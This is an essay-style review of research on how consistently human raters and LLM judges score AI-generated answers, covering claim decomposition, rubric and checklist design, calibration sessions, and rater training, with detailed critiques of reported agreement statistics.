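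Direct evidence on whether two people split a text alike is scarce. Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives*, had two trained annotators divide transcripts of 60 health videos into atomic claims. The annotators agreed 92% of the time. The researchers did not correct this figure for chance, because nobody can list every possible claim that neither annotator wrote. The 652 statements in the transcripts yielded 1,191 claims, an average of fewer than two each, so many statements probably needed little splitting. Long, dense sentences in a medical answer could be harder to split. Annotating the videos and settling disagreements took around 400 hours, including work on several other kinds of label.

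People can also judge how well a model has split a text into claims. In a study by Magomere and colleagues, three of the team rated the claims drawn from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They used five criteria, including whether the claims were checkable, clear, complete and free of repetition. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.5 to 0.88 across these. Even specialists who had worked on the same project, and had presumably discussed what a good claim looks like, agreed only moderately on at least one criterion.

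Splitting a text into claims can cause two further faults. A claim can lose its context, as in "he received the Nobel Prize" with no indication of who "he" is. Raters then have to guess or check the original text, and they may not all do the same. The split can also drop content. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) had four language models split news items and counted how many of the names, dates, numbers and similar details were kept. The models lost between 5% and 18% of them, compared with almost none in sentences from Wikipedia. The count of losses includes some harmless rewordings, so the real figures are probably lower.

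The rule for what counts as an atomic claim can vary widely. Tran and colleagues let a claim keep several details as long as it has only one main statement, so "the vaccine reduced symptoms by 35% in Phase II trials" counts as a single claim. QAPyramid would break it into several question-answer pairs.

Most evaluators give every rater the same list of claims so that raters don't disagree about how to split the text. This is sensible, but it hides faults in the list. If the list leaves out a false date, no rater judges the date, so they can't disagree about it. Agreement might even go up if the missing claim would have been hard to judge.

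### Ratings of the same items since 2025

Few recent studies seem to report how well human raters agree on both whole texts and parts of the same texts. Two from 2025 and 2026 do, and only one of them concerns long answers.

For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 300 answers to patients' medical questions, a third written by physicians and the rest by two language models. Six physicians rated the answers, with three assigned to each. The same physicians rated each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, judging up to six sentences, and for roughly half the answers they rated the sentences first. Using the same raters avoids LongEval's problem of different raters, although the physicians may have remembered some answers the second time. A sentence is a larger unit than an atomic claim and can mix true and false statements.

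The agreement figures here are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance alone would spread verdicts evenly over the available labels. The last column gives two figures, one for agreement on individual sentences and one for agreement on the whole answer, after the sentence verdicts are combined into a single yes-or-no verdict.

| Criterion | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
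| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that judging sentences improves agreement on factual criteria and that whole-answer ratings suit criteria that depend on context. Agreement on relevance fell a lot when physicians judged sentences, which makes sense because a sentence of background may look irrelevant alone but help the answer as a whole. The physicians also said that judging sentences was harder when context mattered. Agreement on risks was poor with both methods, probably because raters have to think of the warnings an answer should have given.

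The gain for correctness is less convincing. In the sentence-level ratings, the average correctness scores for the three sources of answers were 0.98, 0.93 and 0.99, so nearly every verdict was positive. If those averages are roughly the share of positive verdicts, two raters who said "correct" at random about 97% of the time would get a Randolph's kappa of about 0.87 with two labels and 0.90 with three. The physicians' figures were 0.88 and 0.90. They may well have judged carefully, but Randolph's kappa can't distinguish careful judgment from a habit of saying "correct". Fleiss' kappa, which LongEval reports for its clauses, would have been more informative.

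Part of the change may also come from narrowing the question. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the models' answers, but 0.99 when rated by sentence. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked them down for explaining less, even though the criterion was correctness. If so, rating by sentence kept length from affecting the correctness scores. That is an improvement if the evaluator wants to know whether the statements are true, but it would hide the fault in an answer so brief that it misleads.

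Rating an answer sentence by sentence took physicians 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. For nearly the same cost, the researchers could have had twice as many physicians rate each whole answer, which would clearly have been better for relevance. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a judge, sentence-level instructions did not consistently bring its ratings closer to the physicians'.

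The other study, *VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026), had seven people rate how well 30 images matched their captions or prompts, both overall and for each of 460 atomic claims. The average kappa between pairs of raters, with larger disagreements counting for more, was 0.602 for the overall ratings and 0.564 for the claims. Raters agreed no more on single claims than on whole images, although the two scales differed and most claims got high marks, which tends to lower kappa. A score averaged over the 15 or so claims for each image might still be more reliable than one overall rating, but these two figures don't show whether it is.

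## Experiments that change rubrics and checklists

Claim decomposition changes the unit that raters judge, while a new rubric changes the question they answer about that unit. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed poorly on whether an answer communicated risks, both when they rated whole answers and when they rated single sentences. One possible reason is that the criterion was vague.

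### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and raters must score an AI-written answer on how well it "communicates the risks". The table shows this criterion as a bare scale, an anchored scale (which describes what the points mean) and a checklist.

| Version | What raters see | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
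| Bare scale | "From 1 to 5, how well does the answer communicate the risks?" | The topic | Which risks matter, what an omission costs, whether tone counts |
| Anchored scale | 5: names every major risk and says when to seek advice. 3: names one major risk but omits another. 1: names none. | That omissions lower the score, and roughly by how much | Which risks are "major", and how to score an answer that names them all but plays them down |
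| Checklist | Does it say ibuprofen can raise blood pressure? Does it say the combination can harm the kidneys? Does it advise asking a doctor or pharmacist? | Which points count, and (if the score is the number of yeses) that they count equally | Whether a vague hint earns a yes |

Raters have the least to disagree about when they use the checklist, mostly because its writer has already made the difficult decisions. But this checklist omits stomach bleeding, which ibuprofen can also cause, so a rater who notices that an answer ignores bleeding has nowhere to record it.

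Different people may choose different criteria for the same rubric. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same case differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. The difference in length probably understates the disagreement, because rubrics of equal length could still contain different criteria. Giving every rater the same rubric hides this disagreement, much as giving them all the same list of claims hides disagreement about how to split a text.

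*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), an account of training a language model for legal and other professional work, cites a finding that 77% of the rating guidelines examined had at least one of eight types of fault.

### Human raters with and without a rubric

Most research on rubrics and human raters comes from education. *The use of scoring rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, task-specific, and combined with example answers or rater training, but that they do not by themselves make judgments more valid. The reliability finding is of limited use because a school that introduces a rubric, examples and training together can't tell which of them helped.

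Later reviews broadly agree. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, report that rubrics tend to lead raters to interpret students' work fairly similarly, but call for more rigorous research methods. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade law exams, also concludes that rubrics raise agreement between people. However, raters who share a rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criteria differently. Nagl cites research in which shared criteria made law marking consistent only when markers also compared their marks with each other's.

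The evidence on analytic versus holistic scoring is less one-sided. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) advises that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individual students, while holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for large assessments that only need results for a population. The same distinction applies to AI evaluation. Evaluators can tolerate a lot of random error in each score when they compare two systems over thousands of answers, but not when they check whether a particular medical answer is safe.

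Of the evidence Nagl describes, a German mock exam in public law comes closest to a direct test with people. Graders without a point scheme differed by 5.25 points on a scale from 0 to 18, and those with one differed by 2.94, or 44% less. But the figures come from two groups of graders, and Nagl mentions no random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A point scheme also adds up many small awards, which can bring totals closer together, as averaging over claims does, without making the grades more reliable.

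Explicit rules seem to go with higher agreement. In Nagl's study of Thai bar exam answers, three human examiners applied a general eight-tier grading regulation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the panel and 0.75 where the regulation was explicit. The study did not vary the regulation, and the explicitly covered questions may have been easier to grade.

People can also reach high agreement on long AI-written texts if the rubric items are specific enough. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten annotators with PhD-level training checked 12 AI research reports against a total of 3,695 rubric items, each specifying knowledge that the report should contain. They marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.841 before adjudication. Specific items don't guarantee high agreement, though. Attorneys who applied yes-or-no items to AI answers in *Legal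 Research Bench*, another benchmark that Nagl covers, reached only 0.64. Neither study shows whether the rubric improved agreement, because neither had people rate the same answers without one.

*JudgmentBench*, which Nagl also covers, suggests that a rubric can even make judgments worse. Practising attorneys judged AI answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. When they compared answers in pairs, their judgments had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended quality order. When they scored the answers with a rubric, the correlation was 0.15, and the reliability of the rubric scores was only 0.44.

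Nagl points out that the answers favoured pairwise comparison. The researchers had created the quality levels by prompting a model, so all aspects of an answer got better or worse together, whereas real answers may be strong on one issue and miss another. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers. The attorneys also had a different task in each condition, and comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one. The result is a good reason to doubt those particular rubrics and suggests that a study of rubrics should include pairwise comparison as an alternative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a rubric.

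### Human-written and model-written rubrics

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how much it matters who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI responses with known human preferences and chose difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a checklist of two to ten items for each instruction. Two people then judged 100 randomly chosen pairs with these checklists and with checklists written by Google's Gemini. They chose the preferred response 92.0% of the time with the experts' checklists and 61.0% with Gemini's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

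Two experts independently wrote a checklist for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. The 92.0% would mean little if the experts had known which response was preferred, because they could have written criteria to fit it. The team later spot-checked some checklists against other model responses, which may have improved the checklists but shouldn't have revealed which response was preferred.

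One instruction illustrates what goes wrong with the model's rubrics. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist rewards a response that notices the missing rate and asks for it, while the model-written one rewards correct arithmetic based on an assumed rate. A rater who carefully applies the model-written checklist will therefore prefer a response that makes up a rate to one that asks for it.

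These figures measure accuracy, not agreement, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two people agreed. With the human-written checklists, the two made 16 errors in total on 100 pairs (if 92.0% is their average). They can only have disagreed where exactly one of them was wrong, so they agreed on at least 84 pairs. With Gemini's checklists they made 78 errors in total, and could have agreed on anything from 22 pairs to all 100. They would have agreed on all 100 if both had followed the bad checklists faithfully, because they would have been wrong about the same 39 pairs.

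The experiment also had no condition without a checklist, so the gap could mean that good checklists help people, that bad ones mislead them, or both. The same two people worked under both conditions and may have remembered some of the pairs. The gap of 31 percentage points is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but it is evidence about the effect of rubric quality, not about whether using a rubric is better than using none.

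### Checklists for LLM judges

Studies of LLM judges more often include the missing condition, one without a checklist, because rerunning a model is cheap. Their results apply only to models.

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the largest gain. They replaced rating scales with yes-or-no questions and tested 12 models as judges. Average agreement between the models rose by 0.45, and their scores varied less. An answer's score is the share of questions a model answers with yes, so averaging could explain some of the lower variance, as it did for the clause-based scores in LongEval.

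Having fewer labels also makes matches easier. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a Gemini model's verdicts on 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels. The model matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion but only 38–58% of the time on four criteria with ordered scales, though it was usually no more than one step off on those. After correction for chance, agreement was higher on one of the scales, naturalness (a kappa of 0.719, with larger gaps counting for more), than on the yes-or-no criterion (0.642). Rao and Callison-Burch warn against assuming that a criterion is reliable because of its type.

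Agreement also depends on what the question is about. In a separate test, Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to AI research reports. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.53). The judges disagreed on 14–15% of verdicts for criteria about listing items or covering them in depth, but on 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis. Whether a report critically assesses the evidence is still a matter of judgment, even when the answer has to be yes or no.

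Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* that checklists help only some of the time. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, and eight models used them either to choose between two responses or to score one from 1 to 5. When choosing, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist. The researchers also tried using checklists only where a model's verdicts varied when it judged the same pair ten times. This made a statistically significant difference to choosing in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist type, but to scoring in none of them.

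They then removed checklist items one at a time, with one small model as the judge. In checklists that had made the model's scores less like the human scores, removing an item brought the scores closer about 40% of the time, though the effects were small. Surprisingly, more than 85% of these harmful items were usable on manual review, and most of the usable ones resembled criteria that people had written for the same tasks. People's overall scores may therefore not follow the criteria that people write down.

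The results also vary by model. On two sets of German law exams, GPT-5 agreed more with human graders when it had a sample solution and a grading scheme. Nagl reports that weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 for criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 for public law, though the public law figures are based on only 16 scripts. GPT-5.1 agreed less with human graders when it had the same materials.

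RubricBench shows how much of this could depend on the quality of the rubrics. Across seven models, accuracy without a rubric ranged from 38.8% to 57.3%. Rubrics the models wrote themselves improved every model's accuracy, but by as little as 1.6 percentage points. With human-written rubrics, accuracy ranged from 73.4% to 85.3%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen items from the human-written rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

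### Edits that bring models closer to people

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, score school essays and AI responses to instructions using edited rubrics. People had already scored both sets of texts using the original rubrics. The experiment therefore shows which edits make the models score more like those people, but it doesn't show whether the edits would help people agree with each other.

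They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of texts. It is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The models scored the analytic criteria all in one request, in one request per criterion, or in one request per criterion with three scored examples and any available extra context.

On the essays, the full set of edits helped GPT-4o consistently. For word choice on one essay task, tau rose from 0.439 with a single request to 0.554 with all the edits. For content on another task, tau barely changed, from 0.696 to 0.698. Adding examples and context to the separate requests produced a significant gain for GPT-4o on all 13 combinations of essay task and criterion. For Llama, it produced significant gains on two combinations and significant losses on three.

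Separate requests were significantly better than a single request for Llama on 11 of the 13, but for GPT-4o they were significantly better on six and worse on four. They made a much bigger difference for checklists about whether a response followed its instructions, where GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions in one request and 0.464 when it answered them separately. Llama's results were almost the same. In a single request, both models tended to answer yes to everything, which would have raised their agreement with each other while making their scores nearly useless.

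Huynh and colleagues expected analytic rubrics to produce higher agreement than holistic ones, but the analytic rubrics did not do so consistently. On one essay task, GPT-4o matched people better on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score. On the other two tasks, it matched them better on the overall score than on most of the criteria. The researchers suggest that the first task's holistic rubric was especially complex, and conclude that complexity lowers agreement. That is plausible, but they did not vary a rubric's complexity while keeping everything else the same. On the first task, Llama also matched people better on the overall score than on any of the five criteria, which the explanation doesn't predict.

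The two kinds of rubric are hard to compare on the essays because different people gave the overall and analytic scores, using somewhat different criteria. The instruction-following data allow a cleaner comparison because the same three experts gave each response an overall score and answered a checklist about it. Tau between their overall and checklist scores was only about 0.53. One possible reason is that a checklist score counts every item equally, while a person may care much more about some items than others. This fits the finding by Furuhashi and colleagues, who used some of the same data, that some reasonable items made scores less like people's.

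### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree most about certain clauses in a rubric, an obvious remedy is to clarify those clauses. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five LLM judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). Before the evaluation began, they registered their hypotheses, measures and tests in their own version-controlled file, not in a public registry. They later changed some settings, but made and listed those changes before any evaluation call.

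The experiment used three datasets with human scores: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (chatbot replies). It had four steps.

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each SummEval and USR rubric into sub-criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were.
2. The five judges marked each sub-criterion on a fifth of the texts, and the researchers found the ones on which pairs of judges most often gave different verdicts.
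3. The editor rewrote those clauses, using the disputed texts and the judges' explanations. It added examples where all five judges had agreed on clear passes and failures.
4. The judges scored the remaining texts with the new rubric.

Neither the selection nor the editing used human scores. Other researchers drop disputed criteria, whereas Han and Kim kept them and changed the wording.

Any edit might raise agreement, if only by adding detail, so as a control the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses under the same instructions. The table shows the alpha between the five judges and how well their combined scores agreed with people. Han and Kim measured agreement with people using tau for SummEval, macro F1 (an accuracy measure) for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR.

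| Rubric | SummEval: judges | SummEval: people | HealthBench: judges | HealthBench: people | USR: judges | USR: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Listed as sub-criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| List with disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| List with other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |
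| Original rewritten in one go | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control, so the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with the human experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), which is no evidence of an improvement but doesn't rule out a small one.

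Neither of the other datasets met the standard Han and Kim set in advance, which required a rise in alpha of at least 0.05 and an interval that excluded zero. Alpha rose by 0.027 on USR and fell slightly on HealthBench. The HealthBench test was weak because the editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the verdicts.

Merely listing the sub-criteria lowered alpha slightly on SummEval and HealthBench, whereas CheckEval had a gain of 0.45. The judges in Han and Kim's main evaluation still gave one score and had to decide for themselves how the listed items should affect it. CheckEval collects an answer to every question and combines the answers by a fixed rule. That rule may be responsible for much of the gain.

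The judges may have come to agree more with each other without getting closer to people because the editor had to choose one reading of each ambiguous clause. The new wording led the judges to converge on that reading, but the editor had no way to know which reading the human experts had used. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others, although none of these differences was statistically clear. Three of the judges also belong to the same model family as the editor, and might have found its wording easier to follow than other models or people would.

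Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This seems sensible, though they did not test it.

Their preliminary checks also revealed a badly worded yes-or-no criterion, which a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Two of the judges passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed but then recorded the criterion as met. The two judges agreed on the wrong verdict, and positive wording would probably have prevented the error.

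### The missing trial with people

None of these studies randomly assigned people from a single pool to use either a rubric or a brief instruction and had them all score the same long AI answers. The German exam study compared graders with and without a grading scheme, but they were grading students' work. *DRBench Pro* used long AI reports, but all its annotators had the rubric.

The experiments on models can't show how these changes would affect human raters. A separate request for each criterion works because the model starts afresh every time, while a person who has just marked an answer down for accuracy still remembers that when judging its clarity. Examples may also affect people differently. They could teach a rater how to interpret a criterion, or just lead the rater to look for superficial similarities to the examples.

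A trial with people could be fairly small. Forty raters might each score the same 60 answers, with ten randomly assigned to each of four conditions: a brief instruction, an anchored scale, a checklist, and the same checklist with scored examples. Each condition would yield ten independent scores per answer, enough for a useful estimate of single-rater reliability. Recording the time spent would show whether the checklist improved reliability more than using the same time for additional raters. The fourth condition would separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the checklist, since the education studies often combine the two.

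## Before-and-after studies and trials of rater calibration

Even with a carefully worded rubric, raters have to work out how it applies to each answer. Calibration sessions let them practise this before the main rating begins. Several studies of AI outputs report that agreement rose between a first and a second round, but in most of them something other than better-calibrated raters could explain the rise. Most controlled trials of rater training come from research on staff appraisal.

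### How a session works

Suppose three people are about to rate 500 AI-written medical answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, and again for completeness. A coordinator picks ten other answers, ranging from excellent to poor, and each rater scores all ten alone and notes the reasons. Scoring alone gives the coordinator a baseline and prevents the first person who speaks from influencing the others' scores.

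Next the coordinator compares the scores one criterion at a time, because different patterns of disagreement need different remedies. On accuracy, the raters might average 3.9, 3.8 and 2.9 because the third rater is more severe and scores almost every answer about a point lower. On completeness, all three might average 3.5 but differ by two or three points on some answers, which suggests that they interpret the criterion differently or notice different omissions.

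The group then discusses the largest gaps. If one rater overlooked an error, the others can point it out and nobody needs a new rule. If two raters understand "complete" differently, they have to choose a reading, and the coordinator writes it into the guidance with the disputed answer as an example. For severity, it helps to agree on sample answers that deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4. Afterwards the raters work alone again, on new answers.

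The team also needs to decide in advance when to stop running calibration rounds. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of answers in the long run, and the team keeps running rounds of ten new answers until they agree on at least eight. Even if the raters never improve, they have a 38% chance of reaching eight in any given round and a 76% chance of doing so within three rounds. Fixing the number of rounds beforehand avoids this problem. Im planned one meeting and one re-rating, and ran no further rounds to reach a target.

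Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied AI advice in which reassurance replaces useful help. They first scored ten shared responses for calibration, then independently scored 4,134 responses in batches of up to 20. They discussed gaps of two or more points on a four-point scale.

They point out that two people who wrote a rubric together will agree closely "almost by construction", so they also hired two outside raters to score 191 of the responses. Weighted kappa between the outside raters was 0.79 to 0.89 on the three criteria, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 between the authors on the same responses. People who hadn't helped write the rubric could therefore apply it almost as consistently as those who had. But nobody scored the responses without the calibration round or without the rubric, so the study doesn't show how much either contributed.

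### Second looks at the largest disagreements

The best-known rise in agreement comes from *SummEval* (2020), which produced the scored news summaries that Han and Kim later used to test LLM judges. Three experts who had written about summarization rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.4132 after the first round to 0.7127 after the second.

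In the second round, however, the experts rechecked only scores that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and they could see the others' scores. They discussed contested cases when they thought it necessary. This is adjudication, so the 0.71 doesn't predict how well the same three people would agree on a new set of summaries.

Rechecking only the largest gaps raises alpha even if the raters learn nothing. Suppose that among 100 pairs of scores, 50 match, 32 differ by one point, 10 differ by two and 8 differ by three. For numerical scores, alpha squares each gap, so the total disagreement is

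32 × 1 + 10 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 144.

The eight widest pairs account for half of this total. If the raters score those eight again, as inconsistently as before, the new pairs will contribute an average of about 1.44 each, or 12 in all, and the total will fall to about 84. An alpha that started at 0.41 would rise to about 0.66, assuming the disagreement expected by chance stays the same. The distribution is invented, but the example shows that selective rechecking could produce most of a rise like the one in *SummEval*, because the raters rescore their unlucky mismatches and keep all their lucky matches.

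The rules in *SummEval* also put pressure on outliers. If two experts' scores were within a point of each other and the third's was far away, the third had to recheck. That makes sense if the third expert made a mistake, but that expert might also be the only one who noticed a false statement. *SummEval* acknowledges that showing experts each other's scores could pull them towards the average, and reports encouraging them to remain critical.

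The 0.71 also doesn't show that experts agree more than crowdworkers do. Five crowdworkers rated the same summaries once, with an alpha of 0.4920, so the comparable figure for the experts is 0.4132, from before they saw each other's scores.

*One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) followed a similar procedure for summaries of product reviews. Three master's students with experience in the field scored 416 summaries on seven criteria. When any two scores differed by two points or more, the students discussed the summary until all three scores were within one point of each other. Average alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

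The procedure practically guaranteed a large rise in agreement, because it didn't allow a gap of more than one point between raters' scores to remain. The criteria with the lowest initial agreement gained the most. Alpha for specificity (whether a summary gives detailed rather than generic opinions) rose from 0.34 to 0.76, while alpha for covering the main topics of the reviews rose from 0.64 to 0.82. The paper sensibly used the first-round scores to test how well automatic measures matched human ratings.

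*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), another study of product summaries, reports that human raters' alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds. It attributes the improvement on relevance to fuller guidelines that standardised how raters judged which product details were important. Better guidance could plausibly have this effect, but comparing two rounds can't separate it from the effect of having a second round.

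### A workshop followed by different conversations

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, came closer to testing whether calibration carries over to new material. Their benchmark, Cognitive Atrophy Bench, measures whether AI replies to people seeking mental-health support encourage users to think for themselves or do the thinking for them. Seven graduate trainees in clinical fields scored replies from five models on 20 attributes, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then scored again. According to the paper's appendix, the second round used a different set of conversations.

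Three clinical experts had agreed on reference scores for both rounds. The table shows how often each trainee matched these scores. On six of the attributes, some neighbouring scores counted as a match.

| Reviewer | First round | Second round | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
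| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 (later excluded) | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The six retained reviewers gained 4.6 points on average, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that the calibration was effective. Including the seventh reviewer lowers the average gain to 3.8 points. The six also moved closer together, with the gap between their highest and lowest scores narrowing from 12.9 points to 6.7, but among all seven the gap widened slightly, from 12.9 to 13.8.

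Excluding R7 was probably a good decision for the main rating, and the researchers report it openly. When they resampled the calibration data 1,000 times, R7 ranked among the best five reviewers in fewer than 1% of the samples. But removing a poor rater improves a panel through selection, so the improvement doesn't show whether the workshop taught the reviewers anything.

Other studies also remove raters between rounds. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which collected human judgments of whether AI answers were faithful to their sources, did so after labelling a third of its data. It chose whom to drop with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rate from everyone's labels, without needing the right answers. Such a model can overestimate the error rate of a careful rater who catches mistakes the others miss. Any later rise in agreement would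 partly reflect the removal of people who disagreed.

The gains in the workshop study are also less certain than they would be with 400 independent scores per reviewer, because each reviewer's 400 scores come from only five conversation turns, with 80 scores per turn. Even if the scores were independent, chance alone would typically move a reviewer's result by about three points between rounds. Scores from the same turn tend to be right or wrong together, so the actual variation is larger. The second set of turns could also have been easier, which can't be checked without a group that skipped the workshop.

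Regression to the mean may also explain some of the pattern. Some reviewers with low first-round scores were unlucky and would tend to improve without training. The two lowest-scoring of the six retained reviewers gained the most. R7 also began near the bottom and did not improve, but one reviewer is little evidence either way.

The changes in the table measure agreement with the experts, not agreement between reviewers. In the second round, pairs of the six retained reviewers agreed on 75.6% of items, or 69.3% if only identical scores counted. Without the corresponding first-round figures, these percentages don't show how much the workshop improved agreement between reviewers.

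### A meeting that changed the criterion

In Im's study, two human raters met and then independently re-rated all 120 conversations on the disputed criterion, policy compliance. Raw agreement rose by nine points, to 74.2%, while kappa fell slightly, to 0.306. Re-rating every conversation and doing so independently are both advantages over *SummEval*, although the raters may have remembered some of the conversations.

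The published coefficients are enough to reconstruct the counts behind these figures. After the meeting, both raters judged 76 conversations compliant and 13 non-compliant, and they split on 31. Of the 44 conversations in which at least one rater saw a violation, both saw one in only 13 (30%). Before the meeting, that share was either 42% or 53%, because the coefficients fit two sets of counts. After the meeting, the raters agreed more often overall but less often about which conversations contained a violation.

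The new criterion, which ignores mistakes that the agent later corrected, explains part of this. It removed some violations, possibly including obvious ones that the raters had agreed on. The criterion is reasonable if the evaluator cares only about the outcome, but a company that wants to know how often its agent makes mistakes would lose useful information to gain nine points of agreement.

Deference is harder to rule out. One rater was Im, who designed the study, and the other was a colleague who had no part in the design. In a meeting about what a criterion means, the colleague might accept Im's reading. Calibration should have this effect if Im's reading is the intended one. It would be a problem if the colleague had noticed a real fault in the criterion and accepted Im's reading anyway.

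A coordinator can partly check for this by asking everyone to write down how they interpret each disputed case before discussing it, then recording who changed their mind. If people always move towards the same person's view, higher agreement afterwards may show only that the others have learned what that person thinks.

### A second look without a session

People may agree more on a second attempt even without a calibration session. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked non-expert human annotators to rate the sentiment of film reviews from 1 to 10, match explanations to answers on multiple-choice maths questions, and answer questions about the order of events.

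On a second pass, the annotators saw the same item with an earlier answer and explanation, either their own or someone else's. They could keep or change the answer. They had no workshop, and the guidance stayed the same.

| Task | Alpha, first pass | Alpha, second pass | Performance against the known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review ratings | 0.819 | 0.892 | Mean squared error fell from 2.431 to 1.997 |
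| Maths explanations | 0.685 | 0.731 | Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% |
| Order of events | 0.529 | 0.560 | Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.0% |

The annotators also became more accurate, so they can't simply have been copying earlier answers at random. Someone who compromises between their own judgment and another person's in effect averages the two, which tends to improve both accuracy and agreement. For the film reviews, averaging two ratings would raise a reliability of 0.819 to about 0.90 by the Spearman-Brown formula, so compromise alone could explain the whole gain. Annotators who saw only their own earlier answer had a chance to correct slips.

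All three tasks had known correct answers and none involved judging long AI answers, so the rises of 0.03 to 0.07 can't simply be subtracted from the gains in other studies. But those rises do show that a before-and-after rise is not enough evidence that a calibration session worked, particularly if raters see the same items twice or see other people's answers.

The same procedure had a different effect on language models. When the five models in the main experiment revised film-review ratings, their errors against the true ratings all rose, by 5% to 29%. Part of the increase came from a prompt that invited the models to disagree with the earlier answer. Revision made little difference on the other two tasks. Evidence that people improve on a second attempt is therefore a poor reason to ask an LLM judge to reconsider its scores.

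### Trials from staff appraisal

Researchers who study how managers rate employees have run the controlled experiments that AI evaluation mostly lacks. In a typical experiment, people watch recordings of someone at work and score several aspects of the performance. The researchers measure accuracy by how close these scores are to those of experts who have studied the recordings.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) reviewed four kinds of training in *Rater training for performance appraisal*. Rater error training warns raters about common mistakes, such as scoring too generously. Performance dimension training teaches them the criteria, and behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and remember what people do. Frame-of-reference training gives them standards for each criterion. Its ultimate aim, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), is for raters to share and use the same conception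 of good performance.

Frame-of-reference training is the closest of the four to a calibration session. The main difference is that the trainer teaches an existing standard, whereas raters in a calibration session may have to agree on one themselves. Badawi and colleagues' workshop falls between the two, because experts had set the scoring rules and reference scores beforehand.

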